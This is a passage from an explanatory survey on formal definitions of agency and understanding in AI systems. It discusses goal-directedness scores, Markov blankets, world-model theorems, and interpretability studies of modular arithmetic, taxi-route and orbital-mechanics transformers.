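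### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton's definition gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Like Orseau and colleagues they start from Dennett, and they measure how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random:

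MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( ln π′(*D* | *o*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

- U is the utility function that we suspect the system of maximising, and π is the policy it actually follows.
- The sum runs over the system's decisions *D*. For each decision, *o* is the information available and *n* is the number of options.
- π′ is a prediction of the system's behaviour. For every level of expected utility that some policy achieves, we take the most random policy that achieves it, and the maximum picks out whichever of these predicts best.

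MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policies in order to assume nothing about the system except its goal and how well it achieves that goal. For a single decision, the probability of choosing each option is proportional to e^(β × utility). At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain.

Suppose a system chooses between two doors, one of which is worth 1 and the other −1, and it picks the better door 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives that door a probability of 0.9, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.1. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33. For random guessing it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference is 0.37 nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The same calculation gives the other scores:

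| How often it picks the better door | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG (nats) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

We can read the score as an amount of evidence. Each choice by the 90 per cent system multiplies the odds that it is pursuing the reward, rather than choosing at random, by e^0.37 on average, or about 1.45. After 20 choices the odds are typically about 1,500 times what they were at the start.

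In the last column of the table, a system that picks the worse door nine times out of ten scores as high as one that picks the better door just as often. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They add that anyone who disagrees can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

MEG has several properties we would want from a measure. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change it, which matters because the unit of utility is arbitrary. It is zero for a system that can't affect the outcome. It is also easier to measure than most definitions of intelligence, since researchers can estimate it from a record of behaviour once they have a causal model and a candidate goal.

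If the goal is to keep the room close to 20 degrees, the thermostat makes the best choice every hour. It therefore gets the highest goal-directedness score possible for a system that chooses between "on" and "off" once an hour, which is 0.69 nats an hour or 16.6 a day. A system with more options can score higher, up to 6.9 nats per decision if it has a thousand, so we can't compare a thermostat and a chatbot by their raw scores.

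The thermostat gets this score because MEG, unlike Kenton's definition, depends only on what a system does when its actions have their usual effects. This makes the rock in the pipe a problem again. Suppose we treat its size as a decision with 100 options, of which only one blocks the water. This rock always has the right size, so its score is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If we instead treat the decision as the size of whatever rock rolls into the pipe, and all sizes are equally likely, the score is zero. The formula gives an exact score in both cases, but it doesn't determine which distribution to use.

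When nobody knows what a system's goal might be, which is often the case, MacDermott and colleagues take a class of utility functions and use the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The score depends on how large the class is. If the class contains every function of the system's history, any system that follows a definite rule gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah could describe a twitching robot as a maximiser of expected utility. The score is meaningful only if the class is limited to goals we would find informative.

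### Markov blankets

These three proposals all assume that we know where the system ends. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have tried to derive this boundary from probability theory, using the Markov blanket, a concept that Pearl introduced in the 1980s. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables. Once we know their values, anything outside the blanket provides no further information about the variable. In a causal model, the blanket consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

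The thermometer reading affects the thermostat's switch, and the switch affects the heater. If we know the reading and the state of the heater, we learn nothing more about the switch from the room's temperature or the weather outside. The reading and the heater are the switch's Markov blanket. In Friston's terms, the reading is a sensory state, the heater is an active state and the switch is an internal state.

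Friston's free-energy principle adds an account of what such systems do. The surprise of an observation is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that a model gives it. Free energy is never smaller than the surprise and is easier to calculate. According to the principle, we can describe a system that keeps its boundary over time as if it were minimising free energy. The system can do this by changing its model to fit the world or by changing the world to fit its model (Kapelko, 2026, *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*). If the thermostat's model gives temperatures near 20 degrees a probability of 0.95, a reading in that range has a surprise of 0.05, and any other reading has a surprise of 3. Turning on the heater in a cold room makes surprising readings rarer.

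In 2022 Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected that this approach uses "Markov blanket" in two senses. In Pearl's sense, a blanket is a feature of a model that helps a statistician decide which variables she can ignore. In Friston's sense, it is a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings, like a cell membrane. They argued that the mathematics supports only the first sense, and that the second requires further philosophical assumptions.

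Suppose, for example, that we add a variable for the electricity supply to the thermostat model, because the heater needs power as well as the switch. The supply is now another direct cause of the heater, so it belongs to the switch's blanket. If the heater is off, learning that there was a power cut changes what we should believe about the switch. But we have changed only the model, and the power station has not become part of the thermostat's physical boundary.

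Markov blankets are also too common to identify agents. Every variable in a causal model has one, including the temperature of a stone. Low surprise does not help much either. If the model's probabilities are just how often a thing is in each state, a stone also spends most of its time in unsurprising states. A blanket may be a good way to state the condition of individuality, but the other three conditions have to be stated some other way.

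### The argument for frame-dependence

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent only when it is considered together with its designers, and MacDermott and colleagues consider it to be as goal-directed as possible. Abel and colleagues think such disagreements are unavoidable. They take the four conditions in turn and argue that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that the observer has to make first.

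Individuality depends on where we draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what she is doing with it. Similarly, if a learning program uses a neural network to process what it observes, we might count the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers. This choice can change which policy is optimal.

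Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we use. A bird that flaps its wings seems to be acting, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can separate such cases, but they say its result depends on the choice of variables.

Normativity depends on what we count as a meaningful goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs the same setting succeeds perfectly if its goal is to output that setting, and a rock rolling down a hill succeeds if its goal is to roll down. A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. To exclude such goals, we need an additional principle, such as a preference for simple goals or MacDermott's comparison with random choice.

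Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes we count. A thermostat behaves differently when it is cold than when it is warm, so in one sense it adapts. But it always responds to the same reading in the same way, so in another sense it never changes.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency, which requires all four conditions, also depends on the frame. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof or a mathematical definition of a frame. The step from the four conditions to agency needs more support than they give it. If one condition held only in some frames and another held only in other frames, the system would not be an agent in any frame. But they need only one system that counts as an agent in one frame but not in another, and the thermostat, considered with and without its designers, seems to be one.

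Abel and colleagues' claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is weaker. We choose a frame for a purpose, and some frames predict much better than others. Someone who treats a person as an agent can predict that she will take an umbrella if rain is forecast, which would be too difficult to work out from the physics of her body. Abel and colleagues themselves mention this kind of usefulness as a possible way to select a frame.

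### A test based on information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence. They object that it makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system, so that it could no longer be an objective feature of anything. They don't offer a full definition. They propose a condition that every agent must meet, though some things that meet it may not be agents, and they want it to apply equally to computers and to brain cells in a dish. It sorts systems by how they turn an input *I* into a response *R*:

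- Class I systems multiply the input by a factor that doesn't depend on it: *R* = α*I* + noise. They have no memory.
- Class II systems transform the input by a fixed rule, *R* = *T*[*I*] + noise, and may have an internal state that stores information about past inputs.
- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to what they have done: *T*_(t+1) = *G*(*T*_t, *R*_t).

Only systems in Class III can be agents. Kagan and colleagues illustrate the classes with simulations of a thermostat, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage) and a memristor with a mechanism that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed each one a regular wave and plotted its output against its input. The thermostat's points lay on two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor kept tracing the same loop, because its response to a given voltage depended on whether the voltage had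 been rising or falling. The adjustable memristor's loop gradually shifted. When they raised the wave's frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second in another simulation, the adjustable memristor's response grew stronger, while the ordinary one's settled at a constant level.

A laboratory could make these measurements, which is an advantage. But the classes are less clear than they look in the plots. Kagan and colleagues put thermostats in Class I, yet list one common type as an example of Class II. By their definition, one can recover the input of a Class I system from its output, apart from noise, but knowing that a heater is on isn't enough to recover the temperature of the room. Their simulated thermostat avoids this problem only because it switches at fixed times, whatever the input, which makes it more like a timer.

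The boundary between Class II and Class III also depends on how we describe the device. The ordinary memristor has an internal state that changes according to a fixed rule. In the adjustable memristor, the sensitivity also changes according to a fixed rule, *G*. If we count the sensitivity as part of the internal state, the adjustable memristor follows a fixed rule too and belongs in Class II. We therefore have to decide what counts as the rule and what counts as the state before we can classify either device. Abel and colleagues claimed the same about adaptivity.

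### Agency and velocity

Velocity depends on the frame of reference, but it isn't a matter of opinion, because everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. A passenger who walks forward at 2 metres per second in a train moving at 30 is moving at 2 metres per second relative to the train and 32 relative to the ground. Kagan's objection therefore doesn't succeed as it stands. "The thermostat is an agent" might be incomplete in the same way as "the passenger is moving at 2 metres per second", and we could complete it by specifying the boundary, the variables, the possible goals and the changes that count as adaptation. Kenton's procedure and MacDermott's formula then give definite answers.

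But physics has a rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another, which here is to add 30, and it has quantities that don't depend on the frame. If the passenger speeds up by 1 metre per second, she does so relative to both the train and the ground. Abel and colleagues offer neither for agency. Their frames also include a decision about which goals are meaningful, while choosing coordinates in physics involves no such judgement.

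Kenton and colleagues give an example of how one description might convert into another. Many learning programs consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. When the description has separate variables for each, their procedure finds two agents. The actor follows the critic's advice, and the critic tries to make accurate predictions. When the same system is described in less detail, the procedure finds a single agent that tries to get reward. Both descriptions are correct, and the first turns into the second when we stop distinguishing the parts. But a careless description that treats the critic as an agent and the actor as machinery implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. A general theory would have to specify which changes of description preserve the agents in a system, which merge them and which lose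 them.

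## How has understanding been defined formally?

Some definitions count a thermostat as an agent, but few people would say it understands heat. It is harder to judge whether a chatbot that explains thermodynamics understands it. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to assemble answers in Chinese characters. They take him for a Chinese speaker, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand Chinese by running a program either, because it does no more than he does in the room.

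The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in 2020. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which connects the form to what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning. In their example, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and then starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the cable.

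Others think understanding is defined by what a system can do. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that a word's meaning can be identified with its use, which suggests that anyone who uses "bottle" appropriately in every context understands it, whatever goes on inside them. A common reply to Searle is that he is only one part of the room, and the room as a whole understands Chinese.

### Models and abilities

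In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues try to make disputes about understanding more precise without taking sides. They treat understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T, and ask people to specify both. S might be a trained network alone, the network with access to the internet, or the network together with the person who writes its prompts. T might be English grammar, the meanings of words, or the things words describe.

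The main disagreement is between ability-based accounts, which identify understanding with performance, and model-based accounts, which define it by what a system has inside. Two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time illustrate the difference. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements, whereas EQUATION calculates the distance as ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. LOOK-UP therefore seems to understand falling objects better on an ability-based account, whereas EQUATION does on a model-based account, because it represents how distance depends on time.

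A supporter of the ability-based account can reach the same verdict with a different test. If the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. But no finite set of tests establishes how far an ability extends, and developers can train a system to do well on tests they know about. The model-based account has a different weakness. We would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law if she constantly misapplies it, even if a scan showed that her brain encodes it. Chen and colleagues therefore allow hybrid accounts, which require both a model and the ability to use it.

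### Four criteria

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives a detailed account of this hybrid kind. He offers it as an explication, not as an analysis of the everyday word. A system S understands a property *p* of a target T to the extent that:

- S contains a part M that is an adequate model of some aspect of T;
- M systematically tracks *p* without memorising it;
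- bridge principles connect the terms of M to those of T;
- S can use M to derive *p*, at least approximately.

One of his examples is a physics student who wants to know how many nuclei remain in a sample of radioactive barium. Her model is an equation in which the number of nuclei falls at a rate proportional to the number left. The bridge principles are that time in the equation is time on the laboratory clock, and that the decay rate is the one given in published tables. Half the remaining nuclei decay about every two and a half minutes, so she can derive that about a sixteenth will be left after ten minutes. The model is adequate for this purpose even though real nuclei decay at random.

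A neural network's bridge principles are the procedures that represent the world as inputs to the network and interpret its outputs as claims. One example is the rule that the highest-scoring label is the answer. Freeborn counts these procedures as part of the system only if its developers fix them in advance and they run automatically. Otherwise an outsider could credit the system with understanding by choosing a favorable interpretation of its outputs afterwards.

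### Understanding as compression

To separate tracking from memorising, Freeborn uses description length. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to list the data D, L(H) the length of a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) the number of extra bits needed to reproduce the data from the hypothesis. The hypothesis achieves genuine compression only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The answers range from 0 to 198, so each takes 8 bits, and a table of them takes about 80,000 bits. A correct program for addition takes a few hundred bits. If the program got 50 sums wrong, we could still reproduce the table by adding a list of exceptions. Each exception takes about 14 bits to specify the sum and 8 to give the right answer, or 1,100 bits for all 50, so the total remains far below 80,000. With numbers up to 999, the table grows to 11 million bits, while the program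 hardly changes. Freeborn regards this difference in growth as the mark of memorising.

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld described understanding as compression. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) later presented compression as a universal principle for learning the structure of data, but it calls the result memory or knowledge, which is a more modest claim than calling it understanding. Freeborn agrees that compression isn't sufficient for understanding, because a system can compress a coincidence in its training data. Suppose a network's training photographs show every cow on grass and every other animal indoors. The rule "cow if there is grass" replaces a long list of labels with a few words, but it fails for a cow on a beach.

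Freeborn therefore adds a test of robustness. The system's prediction of *p* should stay about the same when we change features of the situation that don't matter to *p*, such as the background of the photograph. Someone has to choose which features don't matter, and Freeborn accepts that this choice depends on our interests, so his definition of understanding depends on the observer, much as definitions of agency do.

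The compression condition is also hard to apply to real networks. Zhang and colleagues' image classifier takes hundreds of times as many bits to store as a plain list of its training labels. Taken literally, the condition excludes this classifier, even though it labeled most new images correctly. Freeborn refers instead to a system's "effective" description length, which allows for redundant parameters. But description length isn't computable, so in practice most of the evidence has to come from the robustness test.

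### A network that learned a doughnut

One of Freeborn's own experiments concerns the surface of a doughnut. He defined a function that is zero on the surface, negative inside the dough and positive everywhere else in space. He then trained a small network on the function's values at 262,144 points in a regular grid. He was interested in the number of holes, which the training data didn't include.

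To find out what the network had learned, Freeborn extracted the surface where its output is zero as a mesh of triangles. For any such closed surface in one piece, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2 for a sphere and falls by 2 with each hole. This number was 0 for the network's surface, so the surface had exactly one hole. He concludes that the network has a structural understanding of this property, although it has no explicit concept of a hole.

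The number of holes alone is weak evidence, because the grid was so fine that the same procedure would have found one hole in a plain table of the training values. The network's small size is better evidence, since it has only 4,481 parameters, a 58th of the number of values in the table. It is also unclear whether the system meets the fourth criterion, which requires it to derive the property itself. Freeborn includes the counting procedure in the system at one point, but elsewhere describes the program that extracts the surface as a tool of the human investigator. If the investigator does the extracting and counting, the network contains the information about the hole but doesn't derive anything from it.

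### Fractured understanding

Understanding comes in degrees on this account. Tycho Brahe could predict the position of Mars a short time ahead by filling the gaps between his observations. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse, and Isaac Newton derived the ellipse from a law of gravitation that also applies to cannonballs. Freeborn describes an ideal of scientific understanding that is symbolic (people can write it down and inspect it), reductive (it derives the phenomenon from something more basic) and unifying (a few principles cover many cases).

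His fractured understanding hypothesis is that deep learning systems often have real understanding but typically fall short of this ideal. On this view, they track real regularities, but through many local rules whose terms don't match the natural variables of the subject. For example, getting 47 + 38 right is evidence about a system's other answers if it adds by a single rule, but is little evidence about the rest if it has a separate rule for each small group of sums. Freeborn cites a 2025 study in which Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", rather than by recalling memorised answers or applying the general rule.

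He gives three reasons to expect this. Large networks can represent patchwork solutions as easily as unified ones. Training improves a network in small steps, so it tends to reach a patchwork first. Once the patchwork makes few errors, training exerts little pressure to replace it. Extra pressure towards simplicity, such as a penalty on large parameters, can sometimes produce a unified solution.

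The hypothesis would explain why the same model can solve a hard problem and then fail at an easy one. But it is difficult to test, because Freeborn allows that some networks reach a unified understanding and gives no measure of how fragmented a network is. He also thinks that much human understanding is a patchwork. A physicist who catches a ball doesn't solve Newton's equations, and she would probably misjudge the same throw on the moon.

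### What a capable agent must have learned

Freeborn starts with a model and asks whether the system can use it. Several theorems instead concern what a system must contain, given what it can do. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem showing that, under strong assumptions, a best controller can respond to each state in a fixed way. They count that response as a model, even if it is the same in every state. People often take the theorem to mean something stronger, that every good controller has a model of what it controls, which would apply even to the thermostat.

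Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove something more informative. They consider an agent that makes one decision, with a known utility that depends on the decision and on variables in a causal model. They make three main assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the other variables that matter to the utility. For example, a sailor who stays in port doesn't change the weather.
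- The best decision depends on how those variables behave.
- The agent chooses optimally after any "local intervention", such as fixing or shifting the value of a variable, and after any random mixture of such interventions. It knows which mixture applies.

For almost all such tasks, the agent's choices are enough to infer the complete causal model of the variables that influence its utility, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities. The exceptions are tasks in which a variable's effects on expected utility happen to cancel out exactly.

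The proof relies on finding mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes. Suppose, as in the earlier barometer example, that low pressure brings a storm with probability 0.9. A sailor gains 1 point by sailing in calm weather, loses 1 by sailing into a storm and gets 0 in port, so he should sail if the chance of a storm is below 50 per cent. He must decide without looking at the sky or the barometer. An experimenter tells him that she will make the pressure low with probability *r*, and otherwise make the weather calm. The probability of a storm is then 0.9*r*, so he stays in port once *r* exceeds about 0.556. Anyone who observes the value of *r* at which he switches can divide 0.5 by it to recover the 0.9.

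The same method shows that the needle doesn't cause storms. This time the experimenter pushes the needle down with probability *r* and otherwise creates a storm. The sailor starts to sail when *r* exceeds 0.61. If she pushes the needle up instead of down, he also starts to sail when *r* exceeds 0.61. If the needle affected the weather, the two thresholds would differ.

Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, though weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose nearly optimally after such interventions. They conclude that "There is no robust control without 'understanding'", where understanding means having learned a causal model. This conclusion assumes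 that the agent copes with every possible change to every relevant variable, which no real agent does. They expect that part of the model could still be recovered from an agent that copes with fewer changes.

### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents whose actions do affect the environment. Each agent has to achieve many different goals in the same environment. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

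The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and at least two actions. Its probabilities must not change over time. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Then anyone who can see how the agent would act for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ such that

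|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by giving the agent goals it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and seeing which it chooses. Suppose a robot on ice tries to move right but slips with some unknown probability. It must try 100 times from the same square. It succeeds if it presses a red button first and then slips at most *k* times, or if it presses a blue button first and then slips more than *k* times. If a perfect robot presses blue when *k* is 24 and red when *k* is 25, its probability of slipping must be about a quarter.

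When P is 0.75 and the agent is perfect, the formula limits the error to 0.19 at depth 11, 0.06 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. For an agent with half the best possible chance of success, the limits rise to 0.27, 0.09 and 0.03. So even an agent that often fails must have accurate information about its environment if it can pursue long goals. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the limit for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than P itself, so the agent might not know that the event can happen. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about the result of its next action, its policy may contain no information about these probabilities, even if it always acts optimally.

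They tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the method would work. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the strict assumption about every goal, though an environment with 20 fully visible states is much simpler than a household robot's.

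An agent needs less knowledge to pursue new goals than to adapt to new conditions. For example, if the needle on a pressure gauge always falls when the pressure does, an agent can plan for new goals without knowing which one moves the other, but it needs to know this to adapt when somebody jams the needle.

Neither theorem shows that a system contains a model in Freeborn's sense. The proofs use only the policy, so the 2025 theorem applies equally to an enormous table that lists a good action for every history and goal. The table contains the information in a world model, but only as stored answers. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model for planning, or what it knows in any deeper sense. The theorems do narrow the gap between the two kinds of account, because they show that a system with a broad enough ability must contain this information,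 though not that it stores the information compactly.

### Causes, contact and experience

Freeborn's basic definition doesn't require knowledge of causes. A system that predicts storms from a barometer needle could qualify, unless the robustness test includes pushing the needle. Freeborn accepts that his criteria may not be enough for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding. He mentions a stronger "causal understanding", which would also require correct predictions under interventions, but he doesn't develop it. The causal models in Richens and Everitt's theorem are a natural way to develop it.

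Freeborn allows the Chinese Room as a whole to be the system, so whether it understands depends on the book. If the book only pairs questions with answers, the room has memorised them and doesn't understand. But the room could meet all four criteria if the book contains a compact model of Chinese that the man uses to work out new answers. Searle replied to those who credit the whole room with understanding that the man could learn the book by heart and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand a word. By Freeborn's criteria, the man, or a system inside him, would then have an understanding that the man says he lacks. Anyone who shares Searle's intuition will think that Freeborn has defined something other than understanding.

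The octopus example raises the question of grounding, or contact with the world. Freeborn would split this into two questions: whether the octopus has a model of the islanders' language, and whether this also gives it a model of bears and sticks. He leaves both questions, as applied to language models, for later work. In his definition, he simply assumes that a physical system's internal states can be about something else. Chen and colleagues discuss an optional requirement that a model or ability have the right history. Some philosophers argue that language models meet this requirement for strawberries, because people who had seen and eaten strawberries wrote the training texts. Critics reply that the model needs senses of its own, or intentions to communicate.

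This requirement can matter even when we know everything about the system's present state. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. It has never met another woman, Alex B., but conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. If we think it understands Alex but not Alex B., we could not find that difference by examining its model or its performance.

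Experience is even harder to define. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that the girl hasn't experienced it. Freeborn deliberately leaves such psychological features out of the definition so that it can apply to machines. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no widely accepted way to measure experience, and suggest that it may be a cause of understanding rather than a part of it. For example, a person may have to feel grief to build a good model of it, but the understanding consists in the model. On that view, a machine that acquired an equally good model in some other way would also understand grief. Someone who wants her grief to be understood by a being that has felt grief would be asking for more than understanding in this sense.

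## What do tests of understanding find in trained networks?

AI researchers usually measure what a system understands by its score on a benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers often don't make clear whether a good score is what they mean by understanding or only evidence of it. Several research groups have avoided this ambiguity by choosing a definition first and building a measurement from it.

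### A network that adds on a circle

The clearest positive result concerns clock arithmetic. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7, because counting starts again after 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. After about 10,000 passes through these examples, it also got nearly all the other sums right.

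By studying its weights, they found that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. For a whole number *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the network represents this angle by its sine and cosine. It combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

It then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer. A single value of *k* doesn't separate the answers well. With *k* = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost a full turn. The network uses five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one off by 8 scores 1.4.

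This tests a model-based definition of understanding, since it looks for a particular method inside the network. Nanda and colleagues also altered the network, because finding matching patterns in the weights wouldn't show that the network relies on them. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output greatly increased its loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Blocking the ten internal signals that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of random guessing. The network seems to meet Freeborn's criteria for understanding, because it has a compact model of clock addition and uses it to derive answers it has never seen.

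The network's test scores were a misleading measure of its progress. It had memorised its examples after about 1,400 passes. Between then and pass 9,400 it built the trigonometric method, but its results on new sums stayed poor because the memorised answers still interfered. The results improved suddenly once a penalty on large parameters had removed those answers. A test of performance alone at pass 9,000 would have missed a method that was already largely in place.

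Looking inside a network can also mislead if the test doesn't suit the task. Networks learn clock multiplication too, but researchers who searched for the same kind of pattern found a jumble of all frequencies and concluded that the network's method was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the jumble to the analysis, which used frequencies suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if we write each number as a power of a fixed number. On a clock with 7 hours, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis uses these exponents in place of the original numbers, it finds a few clear frequencies again.

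*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric structure in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could produce different mechanisms for the same task. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took extensive manual work and that their measures apply only to this task.

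### Taxi routes in Manhattan

For larger networks, researchers often test whether behaviour is consistent with a model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns ("north", "east" and so on). One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

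A network has recovered the map, by their definition, if it can produce exactly the sequences of turns that the streets allow. A system can pass the obvious test, which is whether its next turn is legal, without tracking its location. They give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each. A program that picks a column at random, without checking the board, nearly always makes a legal move because the columns are rarely full.

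They therefore added two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test checks whether the network correctly identifies which continuations are legal after one route but not after another that leads to a different situation. The table also includes a probe, a simple formula for estimating the current intersection from the network's internal activity. A perfect score on each test is 1.

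| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for location | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Nearly shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes.

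The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys. But when the researchers replaced 10 per cent of its turns with random legal ones, only 8 per cent of its routes were valid. For the network trained on random walks, 97 per cent of routes were still valid when half its turns were random.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. The map from the random-walk network had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. When they added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so a few errors alone don't explain these flaws.

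The low distinction scores partly reflect a flaw in the test. A network that had learned shortest routes perfectly would give almost no probability to a legal turn off the shortest route, so it couldn't produce every route the streets allow. It would still pass the compression test, since the shortest route from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. The compression failures and the collapse in performance after detours therefore count against the network. It is less clear whether the strange map matters, because it came from the network that coped best with detours.

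The same study tested language models, since superseded, on puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression because it often accepted different further clues after two sets of clues that meant the same thing.

### Looking for Newton's law

Someone who knows Newton's law of gravitation can apply it to questions that Kepler's ellipses don't answer directly, such as how hard the sun pulls on a planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition based on this idea, in which a network has learned a world model if, after a little training on a new task, it generalises in the way the world model implies.

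Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation it explained) above 0.9999. They then briefly trained the model to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system. Its predictions at the remaining points were poor.

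In a larger test, they used a formula-searching program to find the law that best fit the forces the network predicted. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a simple method that was given the true positions, velocities and masses, so the task was possible. Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis predicts the network's patchwork of local rules.

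The researchers also gave 450 positions of a planet, and the force at ten of them, to three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor too. But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and didn't mention force, so the models had to recognise the quantity before they could use what they knew about gravitation. Their failure is only weak evidence that they didn't understand Newton's law.

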